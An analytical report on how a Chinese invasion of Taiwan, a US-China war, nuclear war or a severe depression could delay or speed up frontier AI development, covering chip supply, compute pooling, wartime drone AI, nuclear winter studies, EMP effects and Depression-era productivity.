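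*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) is an amateur's model built on the numbers in *AI 2027*. Its results also favour China. In one version, an invasion destroys Taiwan's industry in November 2026, and by December 2028 the leading Chinese developer has done as much total computing as its American rival. The model cuts the American company's supply of new chips by a factor of 18, but China catches up largely because the model also assumes that the war doesn't affect the Chinese company's compute, which keeps growing fivefold a year.

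China needs Taiwan's chips too. According to Stratechery, the American government moved in early 2026 to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. A war would end those sales and make smuggling much harder. Chinese fabs also use foreign machines that need spare parts. China could train models on older types of chip, but Yadav and Reason estimate that this might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much.

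The United States also starts with far more compute than China. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the capacity of the world's known AI supercomputers and China had 15%. Suppose those are their shares of a world stock of 100 when the war begins, and the United States then gets no new chips. Suppose China can make 3% of the pre-war supply, which is generous given Huawei's reported plans. China would need nearly three years to catch up if it tripled production every year, and nearly four if it only doubled it. After 20 months, the American lead would have shrunk from 5:1 to between 2.4:1 and 3:1.

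This suggests that a war would narrow the American lead without ending it, provided the United States could package its Arizona chips within about three years. If it couldn't, or if China expanded its production faster than this, China could move ahead.

Capturing the fabs probably wouldn't help China much. China would need the cooperation of TSMC's engineers and of ASML, which already can't sell it its most advanced machines. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* treats a settlement as a greater risk. China might use a blockade to win access to TSMC's chips or looser export controls, and an American government that cared little about AI might agree.

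China could also decide that destroying the fabs was worth the consequences. Stratechery argues that this would become China's best strategy if the United States alone had AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage, since missiles could destroy them without an invasion. Tom's Hardware reports that a chip analyst similarly thinks China might want to eliminate the chip industry in Taiwan and beyond. But Lawfare notes that nobody outside China's leadership knows whether it expects AGI soon.

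If China also disabled the Arizona fabs, for example with cyberattacks, the United States would probably retaliate against fabs in China. Neither country could then make many new AI chips, and the United States would keep its lead as long as its existing chips and data centres lasted.

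## Would a war between the United States and China slow AI or speed it up?

Losing Taiwan's chips for 20 months would set AI back by about a year if developers and governments otherwise carried on as in peacetime. But they would act differently in a war between the United States and China. The two governments could take over data centres, override planning rules and move researchers to military work, and they could also attack each other's AI facilities.

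A long war would almost certainly slow frontier AI, even if neither side used nuclear weapons. A short one might speed it up, but only if the American government quickly pooled the country's existing chips and used them for frontier research. Military uses of AI would probably advance faster in either case.

Few people have tried to forecast the net effect. In *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a small play-money market on Manifold, traders weigh the disruption to chip supply against the boost from military research. In late 2025 they gave an 18% chance that such a war would make advanced AI arrive sooner. This is weak evidence because traders win or lose nothing unless the war happens.

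### What recent wars have done for AI

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence on AI in wartime, because both armies have had years to work on it and strong reasons to hurry. Their main problem is jamming, which blocks the radio signal a pilot uses to steer a drone and usually makes the drone miss. Software that recognises the target can steer the drone over the last stretch without the pilot.

Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from CSIS, a Washington think tank. She reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate how well their products work, and few drones had the software in 2024, when nearly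 2 million were built and Ukraine began buying 10,000 enhanced with AI. The technology then spread quickly. Short-range drones got AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art, a site that covers the war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that AI capabilities tested in battle are already spreading, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are exchanging knowledge.

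None of this required frontier AI. Ukrainian engineers mostly adapted free vision software and trained small models that could run on cheap chips. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* describes the country's work as focused on immediate tactical problems, with no long-term strategy. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said the drones had "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or locking on to it.

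Russia may have gone further. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which carries no equipment for an operator to control it. But Russian developers build on American, French and Chinese models that anyone can download, and the government doesn't aim to compete at the frontier in its national strategy, which calls for one exaflop of computing capacity by 2030. That is about 1,000 H100s if measured at the precision normally used to train AI, or about 15,000 if measured at the higher precision used to rank supercomputers. Amazon's Indiana campus already had around 500,000.

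Neither Ukraine nor Russia had a frontier AI industry before their war, so it is weak evidence of how war would affect AI development in countries that have one. The United States does, and its forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to identify targets in Iran in 2026. But Anthropic had developed Claude mainly for civilian customers before the military adopted it, whereas the military funded the research that led to radar. No known advance in frontier AI has come out of the fighting in Ukraine or Iran.

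### What the American government could speed up

The American government has already begun preparing to use AI in a large war. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders agencies to give national security staff the best commercial models "without delay". It also calls for a plan for secure AI computing facilities and a reserve of outside AI experts. Most of these measures would help the government use AI, and only a few would help anyone build better models.

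The government could also remove limits on military AI. Trump replaced the previous administration's rules and ordered an update of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. But companies also set limits. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it refused to permit "any lawful use" of its models, insisting on exclusions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later blocked the label. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links this directive to the Anthropic dispute.

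Dropping a leading AI developer would hardly help the US government in a war with China, so it would probably try to force the developer to cooperate instead. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put military orders ahead of civilian ones. The act would work better for chips and electricity than for research, because the government can't force unwilling researchers to come up with good ideas.

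Trump used the same act in April 2026 to support work on the electricity grid and large energy projects. Less than three months later, New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres (Sofi, 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*). In a war, the federal government would find it easier to override such objections. But new data centres would be of little use without new chips. Emergency spending could pay for more American fabs and packaging plants, though they would take years to build.

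Pooling existing chips would be the fastest way to help frontier AI. Judging by its share of known AI supercomputers in 2025, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic each use perhaps 9%. A national project with half of the American compute would have about 37% of the world's total, or about four times as much as either company.

Such a project would have to rework software written for Nvidia's chips before running it on Google's, and companies that gave up their chips would lose much of their revenue. Having the chips in many places would be a smaller problem, because developers use most of their research compute for experiments, which they can run at separate sites. Pooling might also help researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange ideas, since the companies hide their best methods from each other.

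China could pool its chips too. A single project with all of China's roughly 15 units would have more compute than OpenAI or Anthropic has now. The American government might start its own project out of fear of a Chinese one.

### What would slow AI down

A government that took over the chips might not use them for frontier research, because commanders would want them analysing satellite images and guiding drones within weeks. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists this diversion of compute among the ways a war could delay AGI.

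Conventional weapons production would compete with AI development for money and engineers. CIMSEC's *The Grid Is the Arsenal* estimates that replacing the munitions used in five weeks of the 2026 war with Iran may take up to five years. A war with China would probably use up munitions much faster. Missiles and drones also need chips. Many of these are older types, but some could compete with AI processors for production capacity at the few advanced fabs outside Taiwan.

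A war would also damage the wider economy. A 2022 industry report forecast that American output would fall 11% if Taiwan's chips were cut off, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. The *New York Times* reported that the same study forecast a loss of about 16% for China. Investors would then have far less money for AI, although much of what they spend now goes on chips that would no longer be for sale.

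Weapons production would probably not compete much with AI for electricity. CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base* estimates that making the main materials for American weapons in a five-year war in the Indo-Pacific would take 17.4 petajoules of energy a year, less than 0.02% of American energy use. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 0.55 gigawatts, whereas OpenAI's data centres alone had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. The estimate is probably too low, since it covers only some weapons and leaves out assembly. The American Gas Foundation, which has an interest in new pipelines, paid for the study.

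Power shortages could still occur in particular regions. PJM, the grid that serves much of the area between New Jersey and Illinois, supplies half of America's aluminium capacity and 55% of its titanium capacity. Companies also plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centres there, about 30% of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. If the government had to choose between factories and data centres, it could postpone the new data centres and leave the existing ones running, which would slow AI very little if no chips were arriving from Taiwan.

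### Losing people and ideas

A war would divide a research community in which many people have ties to both countries. *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) reports that China has nearly half of the world's top AI researchers. Many others have left China for the United States. MacroPolo, a think tank, looked at researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that about 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States.

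The American government might bar some of these researchers from sensitive work, and others might leave because of suspicion or hostility. If frontier companies lost 38% of their researchers and then doubled their staff each year, which is the low end of estimates of their recent growth, they would return to their former size in about eight months. That estimate is optimistic, because these companies have been hiring from an international pool that a war would divide.

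The United States is unlikely to lose all its Chinese-born researchers. Many are American citizens or permanent residents, and the government could make exceptions for people it needed. In the Second World War, Britain at first kept foreign refugees away from secret radar work. Two of them, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked on nuclear fission instead and showed in 1940 that an atomic bomb was feasible. Britain and the United States later employed both men on the bomb. Researchers who went back to China could still work on AI there, although they would have fewer chips.

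Each country would also lose access to the other's ideas. Chinese developers publish many of their models and methods, and researchers elsewhere copied the techniques DeepSeek described in early 2025. A wartime government would probably stop such publications, and American companies might then miss an important idea.

Secrecy inside the United States could do more harm. If each team knew only about its own task, researchers would repeat each other's mistakes. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they meet regularly to discuss the whole project. A national AI project could hold similar meetings, but its security officers would probably object, as the army did at Los Alamos.

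### A war over Taiwan and a war over AI

China has wanted to rule Taiwan since long before AI chips became important. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on local companies having their advanced chips made at foreign fabs, including TSMC's. China would be unlikely to consider this if it wanted the island mainly for its fabs.

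If the war had nothing to do with AI, both governments would have good reasons not to attack data centres on the other's mainland, because doing so could widen the war without much helping the forces around Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Chinese fabs would probably survive such a war too. A data centre that ran military software might still become a target, as Iran claimed of Amazon's site in Bahrain. Cyberattacks on power and communications could also interrupt AI work unintentionally. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*, reports on an exercise whose organisers want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services without starting an open war.

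AI could also be the reason for the war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country might attack because it feared that a rival's AI would soon give it a decisive advantage. For example, AI might help find the submarines and mobile launchers that protect a nuclear arsenal from a first strike. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such methods. But leaders might still go to war over a mistaken fear.

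Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think China's incentive to act is strongest while American companies depend on Taiwan, and they expect that dependence to last until at least 2030. They still think politics will matter most to China, and that its leaders may regard talk of AGI as hype. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) finds that compute was the leading factor in China's moves on Taiwan in around a third of the most recent sessions of the strategy game *Intelligence Rising*. That figure is a poor guide to China's real intentions, because the players had come to play a game about AI.

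In a war over AI, data centres and chip factories would be the main targets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a rival might consider a non-nuclear attack on them fairly safe, because it would seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation. Such an attack on a nuclear power would still be dangerous. It might also fail to stop the research, because the attacker would have to hit many sites or the power supplies of whole regions, and the surviving developers would have strong reason to hurry.

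A war over Taiwan could also turn into a war over AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes leaders realising during the fighting how much AGI could matter. They might then start secret national projects and attack each other's fabs and data centres. If both sides did enough damage, AGI could arrive much later than it would after a war fought only over Taiwan, but it could arrive sooner if the attacks mostly failed.

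### A short war and a long one

A short war might last three months and leave Taiwan's fabs standing, but restarting them could take long enough that seven months of chip output would be lost, or a year's if the restart went badly. In a long war, bombing might destroy the fabs and stop the supply of chips for three years.

The table compares an American developer in peacetime with a national project that takes control of half of the country's AI compute at once. The developer starts with 100 units of compute and quadruples its supply each year, which is OpenAI's recent rate. The national project starts with 400 units and gets no new chips. The lower estimates of delay assume that methods still improve threefold a year, and the higher ones assume that methods improve only when compute grows.

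| Months without new chips | Developer's compute in peacetime | National project's compute | Delay without pooling | Effect with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 225 | 400 | 4 to 7 months | 3 to 5 months ahead |
| 12 | 400 | 400 | 7 to 12 months | No change |
| 20 | 1,010 | 400 | 11 to 20 months | 4 to 8 months' delay |
| 36 | 6,400 | 400 | 20 to 36 months | 13 to 24 months' delay |

Pooling makes up for exactly one year without new chips, because a developer's compute normally quadruples in a year. This holds under both assumptions about methods, since they affect the value of the lost chips and the pooled chips equally.

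The result depends much more on how the government uses the chips. If the armed forces took half the pooled compute for other work, or attacks destroyed half of it, the project would have 200 units and break even after only six months. Even a short war would then probably cause a delay.

The outcome also depends on how quickly the project is set up. If officials and companies needed six months, and the project had 100 units until then, its total computing would catch up with the peacetime total in about the eighth month and fall behind again in about the sixteenth. Governments have sometimes moved faster. The Radiation Laboratory opened within weeks of the British magnetron's arrival, but it didn't have to take equipment from some of the country's richest companies.

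A short war is more likely to delay frontier AI by a few months than to speed it up. To speed it up, the US government would have to create a national project almost at once, protect it from military demands and keep most of its researchers. The government might do that if it believed AGI was close and feared that China would get there first. It would have less reason to if it were fighting mainly to defend Taiwan.

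In a long war, even a well-run national project would probably finish a year or two late. That could change if American plants could make and package large numbers of AI chips when the war began, or if AI systems had become good enough at research to improve themselves quickly on existing chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI systems had not reached that point in 2026, but that the effect was growing.

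The effect would also depend on how advanced AI was when the war began. If AGI was only a few months away, the chips already installed might be enough to finish developing it, no matter how long Taiwan's fabs stayed closed. A war that China started because it feared an American lead would be especially likely to come at such a time.

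## Could AI development continue after a nuclear war?

A conventional war between the United States and China would probably delay frontier AI by months or a few years. A nuclear war could cause anything from a similar delay to a halt lasting decades, depending on how many weapons the two sides fired, what they hit and how much food people could still grow.

AI development would most likely continue after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with a delay of perhaps up to a year. It would probably also continue after a limited nuclear exchange between major powers, but with a delay of several years and a greater focus on military uses. A full exchange between the United States and Russia would probably halt it for at least ten years. These are rough judgements, because no country with a frontier AI industry has suffered a nuclear attack, and the best-known study of economic recovery from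 one dates from 1979.

### Three sizes of war

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, proposes scenarios for other researchers to model. They include one in which regional powers use 150 warheads and two in which major powers use 400 or 2,000.

A war between India and Pakistan would leave almost all of the AI industry physically intact. India has many chip designers and programmers but no leading-edge chip factory and none of the leading AI companies. The danger to AI would come from lost harvests, export bans and a financial crash.

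In a limited exchange between major powers, the targets would matter more than the number of weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) estimated that attacks limited to an enemy's nuclear forces might kill up to 20 million people. Such attacks could leave most data centres standing.

But it doesn't take many weapons to cripple one industry. The Office of Technology Assessment also examined a ten-missile attack on oil refineries and concluded that the economic damage could be immense. Chipmaking is more concentrated than oil refining. TSMC makes its advanced chips mainly in four Taiwanese cities, and Samsung and SK Hynix make most high-bandwidth memory at a few South Korean sites. A few dozen warheads could destroy most of the world's capacity to make AI chips.

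A full nuclear exchange would destroy many of the cities where AI researchers live. More of the data centres might survive, since many are in rural areas, but they would lose staff, electricity and maintenance. A war with Russia would probably be worse for the United States than one with China, because Russia had more than 5,000 warheads in 2025 and China had around 600.

### Soot and harvests

Burning cities could do more harm than the explosions. If the fires are intense enough, soot rises above the rain clouds and blocks sunlight for years. In 2022 a group of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would then have no food by the end of the second year.

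| Weapons used on cities | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons, India and Pakistan | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons, India and Pakistan | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons, India and Pakistan | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons, major powers | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

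In the worst case, farmland cools by up to 15°C and the harvest of the main crops falls by about 90%. Even in the smallest case, the harvest falls by 7%, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961.

Some of the assumptions are pessimistic. India and Pakistan had about 350 warheads in 2025, most of them thought to be far smaller than 100 kilotons, so they could not yet fight the 500-weapon war. The last row has more than twice as many warheads as the National Academies' largest scenario. If the amount of soot is proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 million tonnes, and less if some of them hit targets outside cities.

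The modellers also assumed that all international food trade would stop and that nobody would switch crops or make food in factories. The trade assumption matters a great deal, because by their figures, stopping food trade in an ordinary year would leave about 5% of people, or around 350 million, without enough food. That is more than they estimated for the smallest war, in which they assumed people would eat half the grain normally fed to animals. But if people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even after the 500-weapon war.

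For AI, the trade in food may therefore matter more than the average harvest. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan import more than half of their calories. They could outbid poorer countries for food, as chipmakers did for helium in 2026, but only while exporters were willing to sell. If exporters stopped selling food for a year, a war in South Asia could shut fabs in all three countries.

### How high would the soot go?

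Critics at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, think that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would barely cool the world. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares their work with an earlier study by university and civilian government scientists. Both teams simulated 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs in the same climate model.

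The two teams also expected similar amounts of soot, 3.7 million tonnes in the Los Alamos study and 5 million in the earlier one, but they disagreed about how high it would rise. In the earlier study, 60 to 70% of the soot reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. In the Los Alamos study, most of it stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% within two months. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* reports that when the Los Alamos team started 5 million tonnes of soot at the height assumed in the earlier study, they found a similar effect on the climate. So the dispute is mainly about how high the fires would lift the soot, rather than how the soot would then affect the climate.

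The Los Alamos team modelled a generic suburb of Atlanta. Alan Robock, a leading nuclear winter researcher, and his colleagues objected that it had less than a tenth of the fuel found in any of the Indian and Pakistani target areas, too little for a firestorm. They also objected that the team had simulated only 40 minutes of burning, whereas Hiroshima burned for hours. The Los Alamos team responded with new simulations that used more fuel. The Los Alamos side has a reasonable point about buildings, because the concrete cities of South Asia might collapse into smouldering rubble, whereas Hiroshima was mostly wood.

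Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists have split by employer since the 1980s, with those at weapons laboratories doubting nuclear winter and most at universities defending it. He thinks the laboratories' interests have shaped their scientists' judgement. This possible bias is a good reason to want independent fire models, but it doesn't establish how high the soot would rise. The National Academies took neither side and listed fires and emissions among the most uncertain parts of the problem.

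The Los Alamos result is reassuring about a small regional war, but it doesn't apply to a full exchange, which would involve many more and much larger bombs. Soot would also damage the ozone layer. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* that unprotected outdoor work could become highly dangerous, which would make farming and rebuilding harder.

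### Electricity after a nuclear pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, a burst at an altitude of 200 kilometres can affect about 3 million square miles, roughly the area of the contiguous United States, though the pulse weakens with distance. The first part of the pulse is nearly instantaneous and sends surges through cables into electronic equipment. A slower part can last for minutes and can overheat transformers by driving currents through long power lines.

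After a three-year study, EPRI (2019), the American power industry's research institute, concluded that an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could black out a region but not the whole country. It expected little damage to large transformers. Recovery would take about as long as after other large blackouts if power companies had already installed protection against the initial surge. EPRI was less sure what would happen if the surge damaged protective relays or power station controls.

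The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) is much more pessimistic. It warns that one attack might shut down a large part of the grid and that the failure could spread beyond the area of the pulse. Some critical components are no longer made in the United States and normally take up to a year to arrive. By the mid-2020s, American utilities were waiting two years or more for the largest transformers. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) argues that relying on EPRI's conclusions would leave the grid without effective protection.

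EPRI did the more recent testing, but more than 60 power companies that would have to install any protection helped pay for it. Its conclusions are also narrower than they sound. The Edison Electric Institute's *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security* notes that the study covers a single burst, while a nuclear war could involve several, along with direct hits on power stations. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, EPRI's Randy Horton said his team had looked only at the transmission system, while a real pulse "would hit everything".

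An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a nuclear explosion could affect data centres, including their cooling pumps, power supplies and network equipment. AI chips might survive inside metal racks, but neither the Electric Power Research Institute nor the EMP Commission tested a modern AI data centre. A blackout of a few weeks would have little long-term effect on AI development. If many large grid transformers failed, hospitals, water pumps and food storage would get power first, and data centres might wait years for it.

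### Why chipmaking would return late

Many industries can restart even if their products are worse than before. A cement works, for example, can burn poor coal and sell poor cement. A chip fab has much less room for error, because an advanced chip goes through roughly 1,000 steps and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, about 37% of the chips would work. At 99%, only about one in 23,000 would.

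The suppliers are also spread across the world. The table follows an Nvidia processor from design to packaging.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Who could rebuild it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | United States | Several countries, for simpler chips |
| Silicon wafers | Japan, then Taiwan, Germany and South Korea | Japan or Germany |
| Light-sensitive coatings | Japan | Japan |
| Newest lithography machines | Netherlands, with German mirrors and lasers and American light sources | Nobody, for many years |
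| Etching and coating machines | United States and Japan | Either |
| Making the processor | Taiwan | Nobody without imported machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Nobody without imported machines |
| Packaging | Taiwan, using insulating film from Japan | Japan, perhaps, for simpler packages |

Lithography is the worst bottleneck. Engineers began developing the newest type of lithography machine in the 1990s, and chipmakers didn't use it for mass production until around 2019. People with the drawings and some surviving machines to copy could rebuild it faster than that, but they would still need the German mirror makers or someone equally skilled.

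Survivors could still make a lot of progress without the newest machines. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100 chips, which TSMC made with the previous generation of lithography. Japan's Nikon also makes machines of that older type, so Japan is probably the closest to being able to make useful AI chips alone. But Japan imports nearly 90% of its energy and most of its food, and it was a target in the largest war the modellers simulated.

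After a nuclear war, chipmakers might also lack the customers to pay for new fabs. TSMC can afford to build them because billions of people buy phones and computers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* includes the loss of this demand among the ways war could hold back AI. People rebuilding a ruined country would want fertiliser, pumps and lorries first. When they needed chips, they could take them from the billions of devices left behind by the dead or by defunct businesses. Salvaging chips would help them recover, but would also remove much of the reason to build a fab.

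If the main chipmaking countries kept most of their people and suppliers, they might be making advanced chips again in two to five years. If Taiwan and South Korea were lost but Japan, the Netherlands and Germany survived, ten years is more plausible. If all of them were ruined, recovery could take several decades. Nobody has rebuilt anything like this industry from ruins, so the last two figures are little better than guesses.

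### What survivors could do with the old chips

AI would be much harder to lose than chipmaking. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and many companies publish theirs. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive, and people all over the world already have copies. A single server with eight large AI chips can run the model. The weights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are secret and could be lost if the companies' data centres were destroyed.

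A surprising amount of computing power would also survive. In 2025 the United States and China had about 90% of the capacity of the world's known AI supercomputers. If a war destroyed all of it and the same shares applied to the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of that year, other countries would still have about 1.6 million. By a rough calculation, 1% of those could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in five or six weeks. (This takes an outside estimate that GPT-4 needed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and assumes that the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed.)

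Running all 1.6 million chips would take about 1.1 gigawatts. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) gives annual electricity use per American as 12,940 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, the chips would need as much power as about 740,000 people. A country with working power stations could spare this much, but one with rolling blackouts and hungry citizens probably wouldn't.

Spare parts would also be a problem. If 9% of the chips failed each year, as in the estimate based on Meta's training run, half would be gone in a little over seven years, and only 15% would still work after twenty. Technicians could keep some servers running with parts from others, but unstable power and improvised cooling might make failures more common. Technicians would also need network switches, memory and disks, which come from much the same damaged industry.

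Survivors in a stable country could run existing models, adapt them and keep looking for better methods. They might well want to, since AI could give medical or engineering advice where the specialists had died. But they couldn't keep training ever larger models for long.

### Would a limited exchange speed up military AI?

Some people expect a limited nuclear war to accelerate AI development, because frightened governments would see AI as protection against the next attack. History partly supports this. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force paid for SAGE, a network of computers that tracked incoming bombers. SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project and gave IBM much of its early experience of mass-producing computers. A government that had just lost a naval base to a nuclear missile would probably spend at least as freely on AI for missile defence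 or finding enemy submarines.

But the factories that built SAGE were intact. In 2026, a nuclear exchange between the United States and China would most likely happen around Taiwan. Even a few weapons used there against ships and airfields would probably close the fabs and delay AI by a year or more, or by two to three years if they destroyed the fabs. A wider exchange could also hit Arizona or South Korea and add several years to the delay.

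Fear could also lead to restraint. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. If people blamed a nuclear war on a faulty AI warning system, they might demand limits on military AI.

Military AI would probably advance faster after a limited nuclear exchange, because much of it runs on small models and cheap chips, as in Ukraine. Frontier AI would probably slow down, unless the war was far from East Asia and did not disrupt the chip supply.

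### Would surviving countries resume within years?

Those who expect a quick recovery can point to the recoveries after 1945. West German industry passed its pre-war output by about 1950, and Japan's economy recovered by the mid-1950s. In 1955, ten years after Hiroshima, the company that became Sony was selling transistor radios. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) describes how Italy had no technologically advanced industry after the war, yet a small group of young Italians with no direct experience of nuclear energy designed and built their own reactor within about two decades.

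All these countries had help from the United States, a rich power whose factories had escaped bombing and made perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods in 1945. Sony's founders licensed the transistor from an American company, and Italy's first nuclear power stations used British and American designs. Most of these countries' skilled workers had also survived, even in Germany and Japan.

After a regional war or a limited exchange, rich countries could still provide this kind of help, so AI work could plausibly resume within a few years wherever it had stopped. But a full exchange would ruin most of the potential helpers. The largest war the modellers simulated includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands escape attack but would still lose their customers, many suppliers and most of their imported food.

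The Office of Technology Assessment thought recovery from a full attack was possible, because even a few million people could sustain a fairly modern economy in favourable circumstances, and enough equipment would probably survive. It expected organisation to be the most serious problem. People won't go to work if looters may empty their homes, or if they are paid in money that others won't accept. The survivors would also be mostly rural, and too few would have key industrial skills.

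It described recovery as a race to restore production before the survivors' stocks ran out. If they failed, output would keep shrinking, possibly to a level comparable with the Middle Ages. In its account of the Soviet Union after an American attack, production also falls before it rises, as factories use up their supplies and close. It assumed no serious ecological damage, because scientists didn't propose nuclear winter until a few years later. If the 2022 food estimates are even roughly right for a full exchange, survivors would find it much harder to restore production in time.

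Australia and New Zealand would have the best chance of continuing AI development after a major nuclear war. The modellers found that Australian wheat would hold up well even with 150 million tonnes of soot, though large numbers of refugees might arrive. Australia has engineers, coal and data centres, so it could run published AI models soon after the war. But it has no advanced chip industry and would have to build one with a population of under 30 million, so AI development would most likely halt for decades. If there were only a modest amount of soot and much of East Asia survived, a halt of ten to fifteen years would be more likely.

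## Do severe depressions slow invention?

A depression leaves fabs and data centres standing but takes away much of the money for new ones. The Great Depression of the 1930s was the worst in American history, and unemployment peaked above 20%. Inventors applied for far fewer patents, yet productivity grew at least as fast as during the boom of the 1920s.

Large companies mostly kept inventing through the Depression of the 1930s, while many inventors who depended on outside investors had to stop. AI development in 2026 depends on both company profits and outside investors, and it needs far more money than any research did then. A depression that severe would probably delay frontier AI by about a year and leave fewer companies developing it.

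### Fewer patents, higher productivity

Applications by Americans and foreigners for US patents on inventions fell 37%, from 89,752 in 1929 to 56,558 in 1933, according to the US patent office's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008). Applications from independent inventors fell by more than 40%. Total applications did not pass their 1929 level until 1965.

Patents granted are a misleading measure for these years. They rose from 45,267 in 1929 to a peak of 53,458 in 1932, when the economy was close to its worst, because examiners were still working through applications from the boom.

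Total factor productivity, which Alexander Field also used to judge wartime industry, rises whenever the same workers and machines produce more, whether because someone invented a new process or because a manager rearranged the benches. In a passage quoted in *Alexander J. Field on the 1930s* (2011), Field says that the United States produced almost 40% more in 1941 than in 1929 with virtually no increase in hours worked or private capital. That is growth of nearly 3% a year.

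*The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003) reaches this conclusion by reworking older estimates by John Kendrick and Robert Solow. The table shows the yearly growth of total factor productivity outside farming.

| | 1919–29 | 1929–41 | 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendrick's data | 2.02% | 2.31% | 1.29% |
| Solow's data | 0.78% | 2.36% | 0.89% |

Estimates of productivity growth during the Depression depend heavily on the final year chosen. Kendrick stopped at 1937 and found growth of 1.6% a year since 1929, compared with 2% in the 1920s. Field objects that 14.3% of workers were still unemployed in 1937, and productivity usually looks worse when factories are running well below capacity. He prefers 1941, when unemployment was down to 9.9% and most war production had yet to begin.

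That is a fair choice for measuring the whole period, but it doesn't show when the growth happened. Kendrick's and Field's figures together imply that productivity across the private economy grew by about 3.6% a year from 1937 to 1941, more than twice as fast as in the previous eight years. Some of that growth came from factories putting idle capacity back to use. So the evidence that the Depression did no lasting harm to productivity is stronger than the evidence that productivity grew quickly while the slump was at its worst.

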